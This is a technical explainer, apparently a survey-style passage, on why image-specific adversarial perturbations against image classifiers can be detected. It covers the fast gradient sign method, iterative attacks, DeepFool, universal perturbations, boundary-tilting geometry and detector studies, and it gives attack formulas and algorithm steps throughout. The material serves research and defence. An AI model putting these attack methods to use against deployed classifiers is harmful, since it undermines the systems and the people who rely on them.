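# Why image-dependent adversarial perturbations can be detected, and how they differ from universal ones

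## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An algorithm changes the pixel values too slightly for a person to see, and a neural network that had correctly labeled the image "panda" now gives it another label. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the altered images "adversarial examples". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still lists adversarial examples among the ways to attack a deployed model, and theorists are still working out how common they are, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

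Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. So the direction of the change (which pixel values go up, which go down, and in what proportion) matters more than its size.

Most attacks compute that direction separately for each image, from the image itself and the classifier's response to it. The perturbations for a photograph of a truck and a photograph of a frog therefore need not be alike, and people can't see either one. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless reported that a small network can learn to tell perturbed images from clean ones, even among images it has never seen. Since what the network learns from some images works on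 others, the perturbations must have something in common, and the question is what they share.

### Images, boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually between 0 and 255. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and outputs the class with the highest score, written $\hat{k}(x)$. A class boundary is the surface in image space where two classes tie for the highest score, so a small step across it changes the output. The boundary is flat for a linear classifier and curved for a deep network.

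Researchers measure perturbations mainly in two ways. The $\ell_2$ size is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single value. Two perturbations with about the same $\ell_2$ size can have very different $\ell_\infty$ sizes. Shifting every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 55. Shifting only one value, by 55, gives about the same $\ell_2$ size but an $\ell_\infty$ size of 55, and it leaves a visible dot in the picture.

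### Perturbations for one image and for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the adversarial perturbation of an image as the smallest change that alters its label:

$$r(x) = \arg\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

This is the minimal image-dependent perturbation. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ that chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x)$, it is $r(x) = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$, which runs from the image to the boundary and meets it at a right angle. The minimal perturbation also meets a smooth, curved boundary at a right angle. This makes $r(x)$ useful for studying the boundary as well as for attacking the classifier, because it gives the direction to the nearest piece of boundary. In the linear case, $r(x)$ differs between images only in length and sign. Much of the dispute about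 regularity is over how far something similar holds for deep networks.

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) divides image-dependent attacks into two kinds. Some minimise the size of the perturbation, provided that it fools the classifier. Others set a limit on its size and do as much damage as they can within that limit, so the perturbation may push the image far past the decision boundary or fail to reach it.

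A universal perturbation is a single vector $v$ that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for it:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

The left-hand condition limits the size of $v$, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. The right-hand condition sets a minimum fooling rate, meaning that adding $v$ must change the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of images drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of natural photographs. With $\delta = 0.2$, that is four images in five. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they set $\xi$ to 2,000 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_\infty$. An average ImageNet image measures roughly 50,000 and 250 in these norms, so the perturbation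 was about 4% of the size of the image by either measure.

"Universal" here means that the same $v$ is used across images, not necessarily that it also fools other networks. To make an image-dependent perturbation, the attacker must solve a new problem for each picture, with access to the classifier or a stand-in for it, whereas a universal one, once computed, only has to be added. One might also expect universal perturbations to be easier to detect, since a detector could memorise the pattern they add to every attacked image, while image-dependent perturbations have no fixed pattern to memorise. The discoverers of universal perturbations thought that even a fixed pattern would be relatively difficult to detect, because it is so faint.

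### Three attacks

The fast method, also known as the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs the network's cost $J$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that cost, which tells for each pixel value whether raising it would raise the cost. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

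$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{true}})\big)$$

The reasoning behind the fast method is that small changes to many inputs add up. If a unit in the network weighs $n$ inputs with an average absolute weight of $m$, then shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction changes the unit's activation by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the $\ell_\infty$ size stays at $\varepsilon$. One such step, about as large as the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. But a single step is crude and isn't guaranteed to cause a misclassification. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the fast method on 50,000 ImageNet images, it halved their classifier's accuracy at the smallest $\varepsilon$ they tried, but accuracy then barely fell further until $\varepsilon$ reached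 32, well above the values at which they considered the change barely noticeable.

The iterative method, which the same paper introduced, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ instead of one large one and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{n+1}^{\text{adv}} = \text{Clip}_{x}^{\varepsilon}\big\{x_n^{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n^{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{true}})\big)\big\}$$

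The clipping keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved decision boundary, and it finds much finer perturbations than the fast method. Metzen and colleagues used ten steps of size 1 and added an $\ell_2$ version, which moves along the gradient itself rather than its sign and pulls the image back whenever it is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.

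DeepFool seeks the minimal perturbation $r(x)$. At each step it replaces the classifier with a linear approximation around the current image and moves the image just far enough to reach the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries. It repeats this until the real classifier changes its answer, enlarging the final perturbation by about 2% to carry the image across the boundary. It needs no preset limit on the perturbation's size. The procedure is greedy, so it may miss the true minimum, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found its perturbations to be around five times smaller than those of the fast method on small images, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. (They set the fast method's $\varepsilon$ to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images.) DeepFool also has an $\ell_\infty$ version, whose steps, like those of the fast method, change every pixel value by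 the same amount, up or down.

### What a detector learns and how to score it

A detector labels an input as clean or adversarially perturbed. Metzen and colleagues built theirs as a small side branch of the classifier that reads the features computed at an intermediate layer. They trained the classifier as usual and froze it. Then they ran one attack on every training image and trained the branch on both the clean and perturbed versions to output the probability that an image is perturbed. The branch handles one image at a time. It receives neither the perturbation by itself nor the clean original for comparison, so it cannot isolate the perturbation by subtraction.

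Detectability is the detector's accuracy on test images it did not train on, with one perturbed copy for each clean image. Guessing scores 0.5. A detectability of 0.9 on 1,000 clean images and their 1,000 perturbed copies means 1,800 correct answers, but it does not show how many of the 200 errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms. The basic version of the test includes every perturbed copy, even if the perturbation did not change the classifier's label. The detector therefore recognises that an image has been attacked, which does not always mean that the classifier is wrong.

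Testing a detector on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images is a good way to check whether a pattern exists, but a poor way to predict how the detector would perform in use. Suppose a detector misclassifies 10% of clean images and 10% of perturbed ones, and 10 images in 10,000 are perturbed. It will catch 9 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

### What "regular" can mean

High detectability on new images shows that the perturbations follow a pattern that a network can learn from some images and recognise on others. At least three different patterns would produce this result.

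Perturbations of different images may share a few directions. The extreme case is a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Adding a single speckled pattern to the images of one digit and subtracting it from those of the other raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for much of this to carry over. In their account, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact starting point, so perturbations should generalise from one clean image to another. They inferred this from linearity, and the universal perturbations found two years later are more direct evidence. Regularity in this sense is a property of the whole set of perturbations, which one measures by collecting $r(x)$ for thousands of images and finding how many independent directions are needed to describe them.

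Regularity can also lie in where a perturbation takes the image. Natural photographs occupy only a small part of image space, which researchers commonly picture as a curved, lower-dimensional sheet called the data manifold. A perturbation may push an image slightly off this sheet, towards a nearby class boundary. A detector can recognise that the image has left the sheet even if every image is pushed in a different direction. Metzen and colleagues favour an explanation of this type for their own results. This kind of detection is more demanding, because the detector has to learn something about the shape of the data and the boundaries near it.

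The attack algorithm may leave a trace, which is the least interesting possibility geometrically. After one step of the fast method, nearly every pixel value has moved by exactly $\varepsilon$, and a network might learn to spot that texture without learning anything about class boundaries. Such traces exist. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, trained a network to identify whether a perturbed CIFAR-10 image came from the fast method, DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower optimisation method that also seeks small perturbations. With all three in their $\ell_2$ versions, the network was right 70 to 78% of the time, depending on which classifier the attacks had targeted, against 33% for guessing. It recognised the fast method 97 to 99% of the time, but for one of the classifiers it identified only 30% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly. Different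 settings of the same attack could be told apart in some cases but not in others. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used JPEG compression to extract the fingerprint and reached 85% on the related task of identifying both the algorithm and its parameters.

These results show that perturbations carry a signal specific to the attack algorithm, which a detector could use. The signal is strong for the fast method and less reliable for attacks that make smaller changes. Neither result shows what a detector actually uses. Dotter and colleagues assumed that someone had already flagged the images as adversarial, so their network never had to tell a perturbed image from a clean one.

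These patterns can coexist, but they imply different results. If shared directions explain detectability, a perturbation computed for one image should often fool the classifier on others. If displacement from the data explains it, a detector should catch any attack that crosses the same boundaries, whatever algorithm produced it. If the detector has only learned traits specific to one algorithm's perturbations, it should fail when the attacker switches to another algorithm, even if the new perturbation crosses the same boundary at nearly the same place. In that last case, high detectability would do little to explain why networks are vulnerable.

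### The two claims

One of the two conclusions Metzen and colleagues drew from their experiments is that "image-dependent perturbations are sufficiently regular to be detectable". They presented it as a complement to the discovery of universal perturbations, which does not imply it. A classifier may have many universal perturbations with little in common, and an attack that computes a new perturbation for each image could choose haphazardly among the many that would work, leaving a detector nothing to learn. Their claim is that the attacks they tested do not choose this way. It does not cover every possible attack, and they proposed adding randomness to the choice to make attacks harder to detect. The claim also does not specify which of the patterns above the detector has found.

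The other conclusion they argue for is that a detector's success against an attack it was not trained on depends mainly on whether that attack and the training attack choose consistently, meaning that they pick similar perturbations for the same image when many would work. Take a photograph of a cat that lies close to the boundary with "dog" and almost as close to the boundary with "frog". If both attacks push it towards "dog" in much the same direction, a detector trained on one should recognise the other. If one pushes it towards "frog" instead, the detector may not have learned to recognise that kind of displacement.

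This is a claim about causes, and it is harder to test than the claim about detectability. Metzen and colleagues inferred consistency from how their detectors behaved and did not measure how similar the perturbations were. This risks circularity, because "consistency" may then mean only that a detector trained on one attack also worked on another. A proper test has to compare the perturbations themselves. Consistency between two attacks is also symmetric, so if nothing else mattered, a detector trained on either attack should do about equally well on the other.

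## The geometric argument: perturbations point toward nearby class boundaries

Metzen and colleagues explained their detector's success with an account of adversarial examples from *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). Tanay and Griffin sought to explain how a classifier can separate its classes well when nearly every image lies a tiny step away from an image that the classifier puts in another class. They argue that the class boundary extends beyond the data manifold. It can separate the classes cleanly and still tilt so far that it lies close to the data, so a short step off the manifold crosses it.

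### How a boundary can tilt at almost no cost

The mathematics covers linear classifiers with two classes, $I$ and $J$. A boundary $C$ has a normal $c$ of length 1 (the direction at right angles to it), and $d(x,C) = c \cdot x + c_0$ is the signed distance from an image $x$ to the boundary. The mirror image of $x$ is

$$m(x,C) = x - 2\,d(x,C)\,c$$

which lies as far behind the boundary as $x$ lies in front of it. If the classifier draws the line where a person would, mirroring an image of one class should give a real image of the other. Tanay and Griffin turn this into a strict condition: a linear classifier has no adversarial examples if and only if the two classes are mirror images of each other through its boundary.

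They built a pair of classes that meets the condition. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that finds the widest gap between two classes, learns to ignore the left half. An attack that follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which produces a real member of the other class rather than an adversarial example.

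Real classes rarely match so neatly, so the theory needs a measure of degree. Its yardstick is the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. With $i$ and $j$ as the two averages, the strength of the adversarial examples is

$$s(I,C) = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - m(i,C)\|}{\|i - m(i,C)\|}\right)$$

The denominator is the distance from an average image to its mirror image, and the numerator is the distance from that mirror image to the average of the other class. Strength is therefore high when a small change flips the score but leaves the image far from the other class's average. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, the formula reduces to the angle between $c$ and the normal of the nearest-centroid boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this the deviation angle, and it ranges from 0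 to 90 degrees.

A classifier can have a large deviation angle and still be accurate. Suppose the data vary a lot along one direction, $u$, and hardly at all along another, $z$. A boundary through the middle of the data, tilted by $\theta$ towards the thin direction, gives a point the score $u\cos\theta + z\sin\theta$. Since $z$ is always close to zero, the sign of the score depends on $u$ for nearly every point, whatever the tilt. Only points with a very small $u$ can change sides. For data that follow a normal distribution, with variances $v_u$ and $v_z$, the share of points that a tilt from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ reclassifies is

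$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_u}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_u}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

In the example, the variances are 1 and $10^{-6}$. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the points.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error. An SVM with suitable regularisation (a penalty that discourages overly elaborate solutions) stayed within 3 degrees of the nearest-centroid direction. An SVM without it used thin directions that separated the noise images to classify every training image correctly, and ended up 87 degrees away from the nearest-centroid direction. Its perturbations were faint and full of fine-grained static, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. The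 2024 paper *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* likewise attributes the weakness to classes that do not separate along the manifold.

The pattern also appeared on handwritten 3s and 7s. The deviation angle grew from about 4 degrees under the heaviest regularisation to 83 under the lightest, and test error was lowest in between. But tilting doesn't always reduce accuracy. Rescaling the digits first, so that every direction of variation had equal variance, gave a respectable test error of 1.5% and a deviation angle of almost 90 degrees.

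### The same example from the detector's side

Tanay and Griffin calculate how a tilt affects the classifier. The figures below use trigonometry to extend their example to what a detector would have to detect, and are not from their work.

The point $(1, 0)$ is typical, since it lies one standard deviation from the centre along the wide direction. If the boundary passes through the origin with its normal at 81 degrees to that direction, the normal is $(\cos 81°, \sin 81°)$, or about $(0.156, 0.988)$. The shortest path to the boundary runs along the normal and has length 0.156. It moves the point by 0.024 along the wide direction and 0.154 along the thin one. The data's standard deviation along the thin direction is 0.001, so the perturbed point ends up about 154 standard deviations from where data normally lie. With an untilted boundary, the shortest perturbation has length 1 and runs along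 the wide direction to the origin, among ordinary data.

| Tilt of the boundary | Length of the minimal perturbation | Displacement along the thin direction, in standard deviations | Points reclassified, compared with no tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 9° | 0.99 | 154 | 0.005% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 500 | 0.03% |
| 81° | 0.16 | 154 | 0.2% |
| 89.8° | 0.003 | 3.5 | 9% |

Because the data varies little in the direction of the tilt, tilting the boundary reclassifies few points, but a perturbation in that direction is conspicuous. For steep tilts, when the perturbation moves a point by $k$ standard deviations, the tilt reclassifies roughly $1/(\pi k)$ of the data. Keeping the perturbation within the data's natural spread, about three standard deviations, would therefore require a tilt that reclassifies about a tenth of the data. In this example, then, if an accurate classifier has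 strong adversarial examples, they are conspicuous.

The table also shows that strength and conspicuousness are different quantities. At 9 degrees the adversarial examples count as weak because the perturbation is more than six times as long as at 81 degrees, but its displacement along the thin direction is the same.

### The step to a detector

This is where Metzen and colleagues come in. Their explanation, that a detector picks out images displaced from the manifold towards a nearby boundary, requires the detector to know roughly which way the boundaries lie. Nobody gives it that information, but it may learn the directions from the perturbed images it trains on. (Their wording can confuse a reader who comes from the earlier paper. They measure the tilt from the manifold, so their "slightly tilted" boundary runs nearly parallel to the data, which for Tanay and Griffin is a tilt of nearly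 90 degrees.)

The direction matters because image space has so many dimensions. In a made-up example, if images vary with a standard deviation of 0.001 along each of 3,000 thin directions, an attack that moves an image by 0.005 along one of them puts it five standard deviations out of place in that direction. A detector that measures only the total distance from the sheet also picks up the small natural deviations in the other 2,999 directions. Together, natural deviations put an ordinary image about 0.055 from the sheet, and the attack adds only 0.0002, about a third of the normal variation in that distance. A detector that measures movement in the right direction is also more likely to ignore harmless noise, which moves an image off the sheet too, but mostly not towards a boundary.

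Knowing the direction of a perturbation helps detection only if that direction recurs from image to image, which is why Metzen and colleagues write that a small detector needs "certain regularities in adversarial perturbations". They offer the geometric argument as a possible explanation of their results. They did not measure whether their perturbed images had left the manifold, or in which direction.

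### Four premises

The weakest part of the argument is the step from linear classifiers to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin's proofs cover only flat boundaries. They hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a "non-linear equivalent of boundary tilting", mainly because the perturbations look alike, and Metzen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the argument still has to be extended to the non-linear case. The resemblance is weak evidence, since other mechanisms could also produce perturbations that look like faint static. DeepFool gives somewhat better support. Its flat approximations lead to very small perturbations, so a flat boundary must be a reasonable approximation close to an image. But that only establishes a normal at each image. The result about tilting concerns a single flat boundary that separates all the data, whereas a curved boundary could tilt in a different direction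 near each image.

The diagnosis of overfitting is even less certain for deep networks, and Tanay and Griffin admit that they do not know how to regularise such networks effectively, or whether it is possible at all. The argument about detection depends only on the boundary being tilted, whatever the cause.

A second premise is that natural images form a manifold. Neither paper tests this for photographs. For handwritten digits, there is direct evidence of a weaker property, which is that the images vary little or not at all in many directions. When Tanay and Griffin broke the variation in their 3s and 7s into independent components, about 145 of the 783 had no variance, and many others had little. (The SVM never tilted along the components with no variance, because overfitting needs some variation to exploit.) The linear argument requires only these low-variance directions. Detection is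 harder if the manifold is curved, because the directions that lead off it change from place to place, and the detector must infer them from the image itself. And if photographs vary a good deal in every direction, a small displacement no longer stands out.

A linear classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes and so 45 boundary normals, which all lie in a nine-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. These are the directions a detector would have to learn, and a small network could easily do so. Metzen and colleagues used ten classes in all their experiments, including those on ImageNet, where they kept ten of the thousand classes to save computation. With all thousand there would be 499,500 pairs. In a deep network the normals also change from image to image, and how much they have in common has to be measured, as was done in the work on universal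 perturbations.

Finally, the argument assumes that attacks take the shortest path to the boundary. The minimal $\ell_2$ perturbation does, but the fast method keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it moves at an angle to the gradient, about 37 degrees if the entries are normally distributed. Two attacks can therefore cross the same flat boundary in noticeably different directions. The geometry implies that both move images away from the data, but it doesn't by itself imply that a detector trained on one attack will detect the other.

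### Adversarial training and the distance to the manifold

If tilting pushes perturbed images off the manifold, they should stay closer to it when the classifier is less tilted. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from correctly labeled perturbed images, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10.

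Since nobody has an exact description of the manifold, they trained a generative network on each collection, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They treated the rebuilt image as the nearest point on the manifold and used its distance from the input image to measure how far the input lay from the manifold. They then attacked every classifier with $\ell_2$ perturbations, dropped the attacks that failed to change the label, and measured this distance for the remaining perturbed images. On all three collections, perturbed images lay closer to the manifold for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and closer still when the attacks used in training were stronger.

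Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. A network can only withstand large perturbations if the classes are close to mirror images of each other, and the shortest way across the boundary between such classes runs along the data. They tested this on two clouds of points in the plane. The ordinary network's boundary leaned along the thin direction. Adversarial training straightened it, and stronger training attacks straightened it more. The experiment shows that the conjecture is possible, but not that the same thing happens in 3,072 dimensions, and they leave deeper validation to future work.

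The measurement on images gives the distance to what the generative network can rebuild, which may be worse for fine noise than for smooth changes, regardless of the data's true shape. That would make the perturbations of ordinary networks seem further off the manifold than they are. Still, the trend is what we would expect from tilting, and it appeared on all three datasets.

Whether a straighter boundary makes attacks harder to detect depends on whether the perturbation's length is held fixed. If it is, the displacement along the thin direction shrinks as the boundary straightens, from 99% of that length at 81 degrees to 16% at 9 degrees in the two-dimensional example. Perturbations of a given size should then be harder to detect against an adversarially trained classifier. But an attacker needs larger perturbations to fool such a classifier. If the attacker always uses the minimal perturbation,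 the displacement is the same at 9 degrees as at 81, and larger in between. A modest straightening could therefore make successful attacks easier to detect. The perturbed point blends in with the data only when the tilt is almost gone (below about 0.2 degrees in the example), and by then the attack has to change the image so much that it may no longer fool a person.

### Rival explanations

The oldest rival to the geometric argument comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who suggested that image space is full of tiny pockets of misclassified inputs, so rare that a test set never hits one but so densely scattered that there is one beside every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are everywhere on the number line although a number picked at random is practically never rational. Tanay and Griffin show that such a classifier is possible by defining one that treats rational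 and irrational numbers in opposite ways, so it is right about practically every number but has errors arbitrarily close to each. They object that nobody has explained why training would create anything so strange. Successful detection is another reason to doubt that the pockets exist. If they were scattered haphazardly, the direction to the nearest one would differ from image to image, and a detector could learn little beyond the marks that an attack algorithm leaves.

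The linear explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is a more serious competitor, because it predicts regular perturbations without any need for a manifold. Tanay and Griffin raise three objections to it:

- Its central sum is misleading. The change that a perturbation causes in a unit's activation does grow with the number of pixels, but so does the activation itself, so the ratio stays the same. When they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbations that fooled the SVM were no less visible than before.
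- Linear classifiers don't always have adversarial examples, as the black and white half-images show. Something besides linearity must decide the matter.
- The perturbations that fool a simple linear classifier on digits are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7. They are a poor model for the invisible static that fools deep networks.

The second objection refutes the claim that linear behaviour is enough. The first is weaker than it seems, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, with little of the independent detail that a higher-dimensional problem would normally have. High dimension does explain why random noise rarely moves a point across a nearby boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that when the boundary is flat, the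 chance of this happening is exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

They also tested networks that each told two CIFAR-10 classes apart. About 90% of test images were vulnerable to a small attack. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large as the attack, and at least one changed the label for only about 2.6% of the images. This is compatible with tilting, which would bring the boundary close to the images, while the large number of dimensions would make random noise unlikely to cross it.

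A theory from 2024 sits less comfortably with tilting. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in a sufficiently wide network with two layers and two classes, a single-step gradient perturbation is parallel to a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder. With the simplest loss function, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is

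$$r_n \parallel \frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

Here $T$ is the training time, $N$ is the number of training images $x_k$, and $y_k$ is the class label of $x_k$, either $+1$ or $-1$. For a network with ReLU units, the weight $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn hidden unit responds to both images. The remainder $\xi_n$ stays bounded up to logarithmic factors, while the sum can grow with training time and dimension.

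Every perturbation is then a different weighted sum of the same training images, which would directly explain the regularity. But if the weights were all equal and the classes the same size, the sum would point from one class average to the other, along the normal of the nearest-centroid boundary, with no tilt. Unequal weights can change that direction, and other loss functions give more weight to hard-to-classify training images, so the theorem doesn't rule out tilting. It does imply that, apart from the remainder, a perturbation can't point in a direction in which the training images are all zero.

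Kumano and colleagues tried to explain a strange result from earlier experiments. That result is more direct evidence about regularity than their theorem, which doesn't cover deep networks or attacks with many steps. Researchers had trained networks only on perturbed images with the wrong labels (for example, a cat perturbed until a classifier called it a bird, and labelled "bird"). These networks then correctly classified up to 77% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They could only have learned what birds look like from the perturbations, so perturbations of different images towards the same class must share content that a network can learn.

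The newest accounts look for the cause inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. An attacker can nudge many features that seem to have nothing to do with the target class and let the interference add up. For a small linear network that compresses its input with a matrix $W_e$ and scores class $j$ with a weight vector $w_j$, the best perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ is

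$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Gradient attacks on such networks found perturbations whose cosine similarity to this prediction was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This close match is expected, because in a linear network the formula gives the normal of the boundary, and a gradient attack has almost no other direction to follow. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that removed the interference by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. All 1,000 attempted attacks on it failed.

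In image classifiers, the fit depends on how many dimensions the network uses to represent the classes. Stevinson and colleagues measured how far a perturbation pushes the score of each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the final layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had only two dimensions for ten classes, but its accuracy was just 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. When the number of dimensions was not restricted, stronger weight decay (a standard form of regularisation) reduced the number the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference therefore explains a lot about the perturbations of networks that use few dimensions, and rather little about those of networks that use more. The weight-decay result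 also weakens the hope that regularisation would solve the problem, although Tanay and Griffin had already found that their remedy fails once it no longer acts directly on pixel values.

If interference does drive an attack, it produces the kind of recurring pattern a detector needs. The predicted pattern depends only on the original and target classes, so all attacks that turn trucks into cars should disturb the other classes in much the same way. Stevinson and colleagues also argue that such perturbations will generally lie off the manifold, because natural images don't activate features in those combinations, but they don't measure this.

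Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, come closer to measuring it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into separate features, on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. At the last stage they examined, clean images activated 126 features on average, images perturbed by the fast method 128, and images perturbed by a many-step attack 351. At the first stage, the fast method's images activated the most features, 46, compared with 40 for the many-step attack and 36 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis interpret the increase at the last stage as interference that the many-step attack exploits. However, they compared perturbed images only with clean ones, and an image with ordinary noise might also activate more features than usual.

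A detector could use the counts without any information about manifolds or the directions of boundaries. Judging by the counts, the best stage to inspect depends on the attack. At the last stage, they would make the many-step attack easy to detect but leave the fast method nearly undetectable. The fast method would be the easier of the two to detect at the first stage.

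## What universal perturbations show about shared directions

The geometric argument does not establish how much the directions to the nearest boundary have in common across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this in 2016 while trying to explain why universal perturbations exist, and their measurement also bears directly on detection.

### Building one perturbation from many

Their algorithm accumulates image-dependent perturbations. It starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding the current $v$ to image $x_i$ already changes its label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that does change it:

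$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

It then adds this to $v$. If the sum exceeds the size limit $\xi$, the algorithm replaces it with the closest vector within the limit. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, this means clipping every entry to between −10 and 10. The algorithm makes several passes through the images and stops once $v$ fools the target share of them. It is not designed to find the smallest universal perturbation, and shuffling the images produces a different $v$.

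Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on 10,000 training images, ten per class, for each of six ImageNet networks. They limited the perturbations to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10 and tested them on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

| Network for which they computed the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rate on the five others |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
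| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

The rates on the training images were within two percentage points of these, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. Even 500 training images, fewer than one per class, gave a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images, so it must have worked on classes absent from the training set. Later algorithms do better by optimising $v$ directly instead of accumulating DeepFool steps. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists one that fools VGG-16 on 97.4% of images.

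The new labels came mostly from a small set. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ whenever the universal perturbation turned most images of class $i$ into $j$. The graph consisted of separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed to one "dominant" label. The algorithm does not require this pattern. The researchers suggested that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, but did not test this. A universal perturbation that sends a thousand classes to a handful of labels must often push an image across a boundary other than the nearest one, whereas $r(x)$ leads to the nearest boundary.

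### Stacking the perturbations of many images

The small size of universal perturbations suggests that the decision boundaries near different images have related orientations. If the orientations were unrelated, no fixed vector would do much better than random noise. But random noise needs an $\ell_2$ norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most ImageNet images, while the universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000.

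To look at the orientations themselves, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation $r(x)$ for many validation images, scaled each one to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

Scaling removes the distance to the boundary and leaves only the direction. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction in image space that best fits all the columns, then the best one at right angles to it, and so on. The square of each direction's singular value is the sum of the squared components of the columns along that direction. Since every column has length 1, these squares add up to $n$. If all the perturbations lay on one line, the first singular value would be $\sqrt{n}$ and the others zero, whereas if they were all at right angles to each other, every singular value would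 be 1.

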